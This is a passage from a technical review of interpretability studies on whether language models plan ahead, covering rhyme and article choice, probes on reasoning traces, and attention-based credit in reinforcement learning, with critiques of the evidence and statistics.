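
Only Gemma-3-27B used the line break. Replacing one layer at a time showed that the rhyme information moves there from the last word at around layer 30 of 62. The other models apparently retrieve the rhyme from the rhyme word itself when it's needed. A probe can still read the rhyme at the break in those models, so a successful probe isn't enough to establish planning. The sample is small, with 20 completions for each of five pairs of prompts, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is far too large to be noise. Ma and Rui counted only rhymes, so their patching results are evidence about forward planning but don't show whether the words in between adapted.

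Jacopin studied four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters and also found no plan at the line break. In the most direct test, Gemma 2 2B completed short poems. Jacopin replaced its hidden states at the line break with those from a poem that differed only in the last word of the previous line. The model switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention, a difference that could be due to chance. The two poems' hidden states differed at the break, so they contained some information about the rhyme, but the model made no detectable use of it.

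When a feature for a new rhyme word was added at the line break, the model used that word immediately in 703 of 720 lines, as in "Around the beach he soon found out", but did not change the rhyme as expected. A study that only counted how often the added word appeared might have mistaken this for planning. Jacopin considers the result a boundary condition on the Claude 3.5 Haiku finding rather than a refutation of it, because that model is far larger.

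In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) are much more positive, concluding that planning is universal and present in models with as few as one billion parameters. They tested 23 open models. For each pair of rhyme families, such as words in "-ing" and words in "-ight", they subtracted one family's average hidden state from the other's and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's hidden state at a single position. Gemma2-9B normally followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the intervention, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

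In nearly all models, the altered rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme does normally. Changing the hidden state at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but this amounts to changing the word the model has to rhyme with, and a model without any plan could still look that word up at the end of the next line. Changing the hidden state at the line break had a marked effect only in Gemma2-9B and Gemma3-27B, which agrees with Ma and Rui's result for Gemma3-27B.

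To test whether the words before the rhyme adapt to it, Maar and colleagues removed the last words of the second lines and had each model complete them without the first line. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, and about as often for lines written under the intervention as for ordinary ones. The subject of the first line can't easily explain the second finding, because the intervention changes the rhyme but not the first line.

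Hanna and Ameisen used a different test on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and found little backward planning. They weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a new one. The larger models then used the new rhyme in about 40 percent of couplets. Without the intervention, the 14-billion-parameter model rhymes correctly in 60 percent. The researchers then removed the last word from second lines written with and without the intervention, and had the model complete both kinds with the intervention on. The new rhyme appeared equally often in both, so the words written under the intervention had not made it more likely.

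This test may be less sensitive, because the intervention pushed the model toward the new rhyme in both cases, which could have hidden a small contribution from the line itself. The two studies also used different models and different ways of changing the rhyme. Together, the results suggest a coming rhyme influences the words before it in many open models, though weakly in smaller ones. A plan stored at the line break, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, is much rarer.

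### Articles and code

Plans are easier to find over shorter distances. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the profession that follows. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a".

Features for "accountant" were active at "is", before the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five in cases where the model had failed made "an" more likely. Neither change had much effect where the correct article was "a", which the models tend to write by default.

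The "accountant" features might have raised the score of "an" directly. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by repeating the interventions with all other features held fixed, and the effects became much smaller. The planned noun therefore seems to act largely through separate features for the article, which is how a plan would work. Maar and colleagues found the same kind of effect in all 23 of their models. When they changed a hidden state at the end of a question to favor a noun like "heart" over one like "eye", the models wrote "a" more often and "an" less often.

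Nainani and colleagues ran their test on 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B had solved. They labeled 13 as planning, 11 as improvisation, and 36 as neither. On the carrot couplet, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met both conditions, and features for "habit" affected the output only right before that word.

The base model, which had no instruction tuning, solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. Nainani and colleagues infer that instruction tuning improves a model's choice among plans. In one task, the base model was also preparing a wrong token, and suppressing the features for that token led it to the correct formula. The lower score on planned tasks could also mean that those tasks are harder.

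One example also casts some doubt on how the test locates plans. In it, the model writes a function for the *n*-th tetrahedral number using the formula *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. The test traces the plan for the "2" back to a feature in the lowest layer at the word "find", near the start of the prompt. The prompts open with a fixed sentence followed by "Write a function to", so the model had probably not yet processed the words "tetrahedral number" at that point. Subtracting the feature changed the program, but a feature at that position can hardly have been a plan for this particular formula.

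### How far ahead reasoning traces can be read

None of these tasks involves a long reasoning trace. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes on traces from twelve tasks, including GSM8K. They used Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen2.5 model that they had trained on those tasks. From the hidden state at each token, the probes predicted the next eight tokens, the final answer and the length of the whole trace.

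For the smaller model, the probe's top five guesses included the actual token more than half the time for the next two tokens. Accuracy generally declined for tokens further ahead, except in tasks where the traces follow a fixed pattern. Ma and Rui found a similar decline in general text, where probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The rhyme word also comes about eight tokens after the line break but is much easier to detect at the break, so foresight seems to depend on whether the text requires it.

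In a task called Parity, the model counts how often a digit occurs in a sequence and says whether the count is even or odd. The probe gave the correct answer a probability near chance after the fourth-, third- and second-to-last digits (0.49, 0.51 and 0.51), and 0.97 after the last one.

Xu and colleagues conclude that models have a "myopic horizon". This is convincing for Parity, but every counted digit in that task can reverse the answer, so the model could know the answer earlier only by silently counting the rest of the sequence. The result shows that the model doesn't do this, but doesn't rule out that it plans the wording of a step a few tokens ahead.

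On questions that rely on knowledge or common sense, the probes could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the trace. These predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning, so they probably reflect an initial guess. The length of the trace was mostly hard to predict. It was easy in Parity, but only because longer sequences take longer to count.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoid training a probe for a particular target. They compress groups of hidden states into a limited number of codes and measure the mutual information between the codes for different parts of a text:

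$$I(Z_A; Z_B) = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here *p*(*a*, *b*) is how often code *a* for the first part occurs with code *b* for the second. The result is 0 if the codes are independent, and log 2, or 0.69, if the first code always reveals which of two equally likely continuations the model will write.

To measure the horizon, they compare the hidden states before the model's output with those of later tokens. To measure what they call branch awareness, they test whether the earlier states also contain information about correct continuations that the model did not write. They find that the horizon extends beyond the next token when the task requires it, as in finding a path through a network, and is short in text governed by local grammar. The models also retain information about correct alternatives they didn't use, much as Claude had features for both "rabbit"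 and "habit".

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues rightly don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Its hidden states would reveal many future tokens, even though it only has to add 2 each time.

The same objection applies to a study that reports increasing foresight. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B for sequences of 60 random guesses of people's heights. They predicted each number from the hidden state eight tokens earlier, before the model had written the two numbers in between. As the sequence grew longer, the share of variance these predictions explained rose to nearly 0.8 for Llama and close to 1 for Qwen.

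Yan and colleagues suggest that a model's early plans shift because a human-written prompt leaves it unsure how to continue, and that the plans settle once the context contains enough of the model's own text. If so, a hidden state at the start of a trace could contain a real plan and still fail to predict what the model writes later. But the models always picked the most probable token, which tends to make long lists repetitive, and that also makes the numbers easy to predict. The regressions used only 69 sequences, with thousands of values per hidden state, so part of the fit could be accidental. The researchers did not test whether changing the hidden states changed the later numbers.

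### What attention adds

If a model stores a plan at one position and uses it at another, attention has to carry it there, directly or in several steps. Attention can therefore show where a model reads a plan. Maar and colleagues identified two heads in Gemma2-9B that attend to the end of a couplet's first line while the model writes the second. They replaced these heads' outputs with those from a run with a different rhyme, at points in four couplets where the two versions diverge. This recovered 59 to 93 percent of the intervention's effect on the next token.

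Both heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they make a significant difference at only a few tokens, usually near the end of the second line. From the attention weights alone, one would wrongly conclude that the model uses the rhyme at every word.

Ma and Rui ranked the heads in Gemma-3-27B by their attention weight from the line break to the rhyme word, to find the ones that bring the rhyme to the line break. The top three had weights of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95, but replacing their outputs had almost no effect. Replacing the outputs of the top five produced the other rhyme in 46 percent of lines, compared with 63 percent when the researchers replaced the entire hidden state at the best layer. The five heads reached 57 percent when the researchers passed on only the information that came from the rhyme word. Randomly selected heads had no effect. The attention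 weights led the researchers to the right group of heads, but they had to replace the heads' outputs to show what the group does.

In this example from Gemma-3-27B, a comma separates the rhyme word from the line break, so the heads that help form the plan look back only two tokens. A head that put all its attention weight there would have a WAAD of 2, which is hardly a look-back peak on a scale that goes up to 10. A model can therefore form a plan without looking far back.

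Weights also don't reveal why a head attends to a position or what it takes from there. Features can help with the first question, and Anthropic researchers worked on explaining attention in this way in 2025. The idea follows from the formula for attention scores. Suppose the hidden state at *t* is approximately a sum of features, with direction *u*<sub>i</sub> and strength *a*<sub>i</sub>(*t*). If the matrices *W*<sub>Q</sub> and *W*<sub>K</sub> turn hidden states into queries and keys, and normalization is left aside, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

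$$\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_k}} \approx \sum_i \sum_j a_i(t)\,a_j(s)\,\frac{(W_Q u_i)\cdot(W_K u_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Hanna and Ameisen describe how the larger Qwen3 models use attention to rhyme a couplet. Near the end of the second line, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" become active and cause the model to attend to the end of the first line, where features for "end of a line" are active. The rhyme features there then activate similar features in the second line.

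Suppose the "near the end" feature has a strength of 2 at position *t*, the "end of a line" feature has a strength of 3 at position *s*, and the last factor in the formula is 0.5 for this pair. The pair then adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score, which multiplies the weight on *s* relative to other positions by about 20. A feature for the sound "-ayed" may also be active at *s*, with a factor of 0. This feature adds nothing to the score, but the head still copies it because the value vector contains it.

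In this example, the model attends to *s* because of its place in the poem and takes the rhyme from it, so the attention weight would be the same for any other rhyme. If look-back peaks work like this, they may occur because a phrase is starting, regardless of what content the heads then retrieve. Splitting the attention scores at these peaks into contributions from pairs of features would show whether features for numbers and names contribute, or only those for phrase boundaries.

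### Whether the anchor is there at the look-back peak

None of these studies looked for an anchor token in the hidden state at its look-back peak. Finding it there would not be enough to show planning, because the definition requires at least one token between the plan and the planned token, and Li and colleagues count only anchors at the peak itself or one token later. For the same reason, even a perfect coupling between peaks and anchors at these distances would not be evidence of planning.

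A plan would have to appear before the peak. If the model already represents its key point when it writes the introductory token, as Li and colleagues suggest it may, the hidden state just before the peak should contain the anchor, and changing the anchor there should change the introductory token. The introductory token would then depend on the anchor in the same way that "an" depends on "accountant" in "an accountant".

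Most introductory tokens are poorly suited to such a test because "So" or "Then" can precede almost any number. Word problems whose introductory words depend on the result would work better. If a shopkeeper buys goods for $40, the model might end with "a profit of $5" or "a loss of $5", depending on the selling price. Researchers could replace the part of the hidden state before "profit" that represents the result with the corresponding part from the version with a loss. They would also have to separately change the numbers that determine the result, since those are already in the text and could affect the wording on their own. If the model wrote "loss" only when the representation of the result changed, it would have planned the result before writing the word that introduces it.

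## What gains in training say about the attention signals

Li and colleagues also used their attention measures in reinforcement learning, giving extra credit to introductory tokens and anchor tokens. The models improved more than with ordinary training. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* presents these gains as evidence that the measures find decisive positions in a reasoning trace. Whether the gains also support the planning interpretation depends on what else could make extra credit for a token useful.

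### One reward for a whole answer

In this kind of training, the model solves a problem, a program checks the final answer, and the whole response gets a single reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The baseline method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to the same problem and compares their rewards. With *G* responses, the advantage of response *i* is

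$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If two of eight responses are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in a right response then has an advantage of 1.73, and every token in a wrong one has −0.58. In the jewel problem, "So" therefore gets the same credit as "25". Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, but limits how far each update can go.

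Li and colleagues keep this reward but multiply the advantage of selected tokens by 1.5. In the example, a selected token would have 2.60 in a right response and −0.87 in a wrong one. They tried three ways of selecting tokens:

- Local-chunk credit goes to the 40 percent of tokens where WAAD changes most from one token to the next.
- Global-anchor credit goes to the 40 percent with the highest FAI, based on attention from tokens 10 to 100 positions later.
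- Coupled rhythm credit starts with the same high-FAI tokens. If such a token has a low WAAD and follows a large change in WAAD by one to three tokens, it passes part of its bonus back to the introductory token.

Suppose "25" in "So, Siobhan has 25" is such an anchor, "has" is its introductory token, and the share passed back is 40 percent. The bonus of 0.5 then splits into 0.3 for "25" and 0.2 for "has", so their multipliers are 1.3 and 1.2. Computing the attention takes one extra pass over each finished response, which adds 2 to 3.3 percent to training time.

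### Results beside the controls

The controls give the same bonus to random tokens or to high-entropy tokens. The table shows accuracy in percent. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles with many interlocking clues. The mathematics scores are averages over five problem sets.

| Task and model | GRPO | Random | High entropy | WAAD changes | High FAI | Coupled |
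|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, Qwen3-4B | 52.6 | 55.0 | 57.7 | 59.9 | 60.4 | 63.1 |
| ZebraLogic, Qwen3-4B | 83.9 | 89.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| CrossThink-QA, Qwen3-4B | 48.0 | 47.8 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 49.6 | 50.1 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 37.1 | 37.1 | 37.2 | 38.6 | 38.2 | 39.2 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 39.4 | 39.6 | 40.1 | 41.3 | 42.1 | 43.2 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B, longer responses | 44.8 | 44.7 | 44.5 | 47.2 | 47.1 | 47.3 |

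The controls matter most for ZebraLogic. Coupled credit gained 9.6 points over GRPO on that benchmark, but giving the bonus to random tokens gained 5.4, so only 4.2 points depend on which tokens get it. In mathematics, random credit made almost no difference. Larger updates alone don't explain the mathematics gain either, because extending the coupled bonus to all tokens in Qwen3-8B gave a score of only 39.8.

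Only the method in the last column tests the rhythm itself, because it combines the two measures that the other two attention methods use separately. It scored higher than the better single measure by 2.7 points on Countdown and by 1.1 points for Qwen3-8B in mathematics. In the other four rows, it scored 0.1 to 0.6 points higher.

Differences this small could easily be noise. Countdown has 512 test puzzles, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 3 points if the errors are independent. The coupled method's lead over GRPO is more than three standard errors, but its lead over FAI alone is less than one. The paper also doesn't report repeated training runs, which would show how much the results vary by chance. By contrast, *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares a credit rule that doesn't use attention with GRPO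 over 16 runs and estimates the uncertainty between random seeds.

The training curves show a running average of peak performance, which can rise but never fall. A run with more erratic scores can therefore end higher without being better on average. The tables may use a similar average, because the 55.0 percent reported for random credit can't come from a single test on 512 puzzles, where the nearest possible scores are 54.9 and 55.1 percent.

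Still, the advantage over random tokens is probably real. Coupled credit beat random credit in mathematics in all seven models that Li and colleagues tested, including three Llama-based models. The small Qwen3-0.6B averaged 26.3 with coupled credit and 20.8 with random credit.

Rewarding the lowest-ranked tokens instead had an even larger effect, lowering Qwen3-8B's average from 39.4 to 32.5 with the coupled ranking, to 33.1 with FAI and to 37.6 with WAAD changes. The rankings therefore contain information about where credit helps or hurts, and most of the harm seems to come from rewarding tokens with low FAI.

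### From better training to planning

The training results support the claim that tokens selected by attention are good places to assign extra credit. One could argue that these tokens also mark where the model plans, on the grounds that credit helps most where the model makes decisions that shape what follows. But that conclusion requires ruling out other properties that would make the tokens good places for credit.

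One such property is how much training can change a token's score. If the model gave a token a probability of *p*, the update to its score is proportional to 1 − *p*, which is 0.01 when *p* = 0.99 and 0.5 when *p* = 0.5. *GMTS* (2026) links the size of these updates to token entropy to explain why high-entropy tokens may contribute more to training. Look-back peaks have higher entropy than other tokens, so selecting them partly selects tokens that training can change more.

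Entropy can't fully explain the gains, because high-entropy credit achieved about half of the coupled method's gain on Countdown but very little of it in mathematics. But Li and colleagues pass credit back partly because an anchor right after its introductory token may be nearly determined by the preceding words, which leaves little to optimize there. Moving credit to an earlier, less certain word could therefore help even if the model had not planned the anchor when it wrote that word.

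Under the timing rule, only credit for tokens after *t* can directly reinforce the look back at *t*. Local-chunk credit favors the peak and the token before it, but gives no particular bonus to the token after the peak. The gain from this method is therefore poor evidence that looking back prepares the next token.

Methods that don't use attention also produce part of the gain. In the same comparison on Qwen3-8B, CAPO, which gets its credit from a generative reward model, scored 41.4, against 41.3 for local-chunk credit. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) notes that methods based on entropy, attention and similar signals estimate a token's importance entirely from internal heuristics. Such heuristics can be useful in training even if no one knows why they work.

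Small changes to the attention measures can also remove the gain. For Qwen3-4B in mathematics, local-chunk credit scored 38.6 with the WAAD cap at 10 tokens, 37.2 with a cap of 5, and 37.0 with a cap of 20, compared with 37.1 for GRPO. Averaging attention over all heads gave 36.5 to 36.7, depending on the method, and counting FAI from the token itself gave 34.8. In each comparison, the chosen settings scored best on the same benchmarks used to measure the final gain, so the reported gain may be somewhat too high.

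A more informative control would give the bonus to phrase openings and content words identified from the text alone. If this worked as well as coupled credit, the attention measures would add nothing beyond grammar. Researchers could also train with WAAD and FAI values shuffled within token classes, as in the proposed forecasting test.

### The layers with the weakest coupling train best

If the coupling between look-back peaks and anchors made the signals useful, layers with stronger coupling should provide better training signals. The table compares Li and colleagues' coupling figures for Qwen3-4B with their training results.

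| Source of the attention | Coupling above chance | Mathematics average after training |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom third of layers | 14.7 points | 36.6 |
| Middle third | 10.6 points | 39.2 |
| Top third | 21.3 points | 36.4 |
| All layers | 15.7 points | 35.1 |
| None (GRPO) | – | 37.1 |

Only the signals from the middle layers improved on GRPO, although coupling is weakest there. Coupling is strongest in the top layers, but their signals did worse than giving the bonus to random tokens, which also scored 37.1. One of the middle-layer scores is listed as 5.8 in the layer comparison but 7.8 in the main results. Using 5.8 would make the average 38.8, still above 37.1.

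Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers work best because they represent the abstract structure of a problem, while the lower layers deal with surface features and the upper layers with the coming output. That may be right, but it attributes the gain to what the middle layers represent, not to the rhythm. Three groups of layers, apparently with one training run each, are too few to show that stronger coupling makes a signal worse. In addition, the coupling figures come from the easier GSM8K problems. Even so, the results don't support the idea that coupling makes the signals useful.

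### Following attention from the question to the answer

Other researchers have improved training with attention while interpreting it differently. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, a team that overlaps with Li and colleagues, treat attention as a network through which information flows from the question to the answer. Let *W*<sub>ik</sub> be the average attention weight that a later token *k* gives to token *i*. Their method, FlowTracer, works backward from the answer to calculate how much of each token's influence reaches it:

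$$h(i) = \sum_{k>i} W_{ik}\,h(k), \qquad W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}$$

Suppose two later tokens attend to a number token with weights of 0.3 and 0.1. The first does not lead to the answer, so its *h* is 0, and the second has an *h* of 0.5. The number token's *h* is then 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The new weights *W*′ send all of the number token's flow through the second token, whereas FAI would count the attention from both. FlowTracer then sends one unit of flow from the question to the answer along the new weights. It multiplies credit by 1.5 for the 40 percent of tokens with the most flow.

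| Task and model | GRPO | Coupled rhythm credit | FlowTracer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, Qwen3-4B | 52.6 | 63.1 | 63.2 |
| CrossThink-QA, Qwen3-4B | 48.0 | 50.1 | 50.2 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 37.1 | 39.2 | 39.4 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 39.4 | 43.2 | 43.4 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B, longer responses | 44.8 | 47.3 | 48.6 |

Dong and colleagues report larger leads for FlowTracer over attention-based credit, but the scores they list for attention-based credit match those of its single-measure versions, such as 41.3 for Qwen3-8B. FlowTracer does not use look-back peaks, yet it gains about as much as the coupled version, which is built around them, except on longer responses.

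The tokens responsible for FlowTracer's gain also don't look much like plans. Dong and colleagues applied the bonus separately to structural delimiters, such as punctuation and line breaks, and to tokens with semantic content. In Qwen3-4B, rewarding just the delimiters raised the mathematics average from 37.1 to 38.8, while rewarding just the content tokens raised it only to 37.6. Most of the full gain came from rewarding boundaries in the text. This result is for flow, not WAAD or FAI, but both also tend to be high at or near boundaries.

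Multiplying the credit of the same high-flow tokens by 2 instead of 1.5 lowered the average to 33.3, well below GRPO's. Training results therefore depend on the size of the multiplier as well as on which tokens receive it.

To test whether high-flow tokens affect the answer, Dong and colleagues cut off responses to 500 GSM8K problems at random points. They then blocked attention to 20 percent of the earlier tokens and let the model continue. Blocking high-flow tokens changed the answer in 45.9 percent of cases, compared with 29.5 percent for random tokens and 14.9 percent for low-flow tokens. In one example with high-flow tokens blocked, the model wrote that Tim "rides 25 times every day" and works for 6 hours and 2 minutes, neither of which is in the problem. Blocking so many heavily attended tokens may disrupt the model generally, so the test doesn't show that these tokens hold a plan.

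### Shorter answers and better places to branch

*ATTNPO* (Nie, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses attention to shorten reasoning traces. It measures attention from the final solution back to the finished trace, so the signal cannot reveal a step before the model writes it. Three language models labeled the steps of solutions to 300 fairly easy problems as essential or redundant. The best head in a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave the essential step more attention per token than the redundant one in 95 percent of pairs, but most heads did no better than chance.

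During training, the method uses three such heads to reduce the reward for redundant steps in correct responses and to remove the penalty on essential steps when a correct response is too long. Compared with the same training without attention, responses were 23 percent shorter in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 31 percent shorter in a 7-billion-parameter one. Accuracy was slightly lower, at 61.8 against 62.2 percent in the smaller model and 73.1 against 73.7 percent in the larger. The attention signal therefore shortened responses without improving accuracy, although both trained versions beat the original models.

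*AnchorCredit* (2026) also works backward from the output. It uses attention to link each sentence in a response to parts of a structured answer, then credits the sentence for those parts.

*Attention as a Compass* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents AttnRL, a method that uses attention to choose where to try alternative continuations. It scores each step by the total attention it gets from steps at least four later, using the head where this total is highest. From the top 20 percent of steps, it takes the two earliest and has the model generate new continuations from each. Attention only determines which steps to test, since the credit depends on how often the continuations succeed.

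In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, branching at high-entropy tokens gave an average of 55.1 percent on six mathematics benchmarks. Branching at the first two steps gave 55.4, and branching by attention gave 56.3, so the attention score added 0.9 points over a rule that uses only position. Other changes to the sampling raised the average to 57.2.

Position also complicates their evidence that high-scoring steps matter. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy fell more when they set the attention values of a high-scoring step to zero than when they did this to other steps. But they also found that disruptions do more damage early in a response, and early steps tend to score higher because the score adds up attention from all later steps.

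Branching could still test look-back peaks better than a bonus in training. Researchers could sample many continuations from just before each peak and from just before similar tokens without a peak at the same stage of the response. If the final answers varied more at the peaks, this would show that more is undecided there, whether or not the model already represents the anchor.
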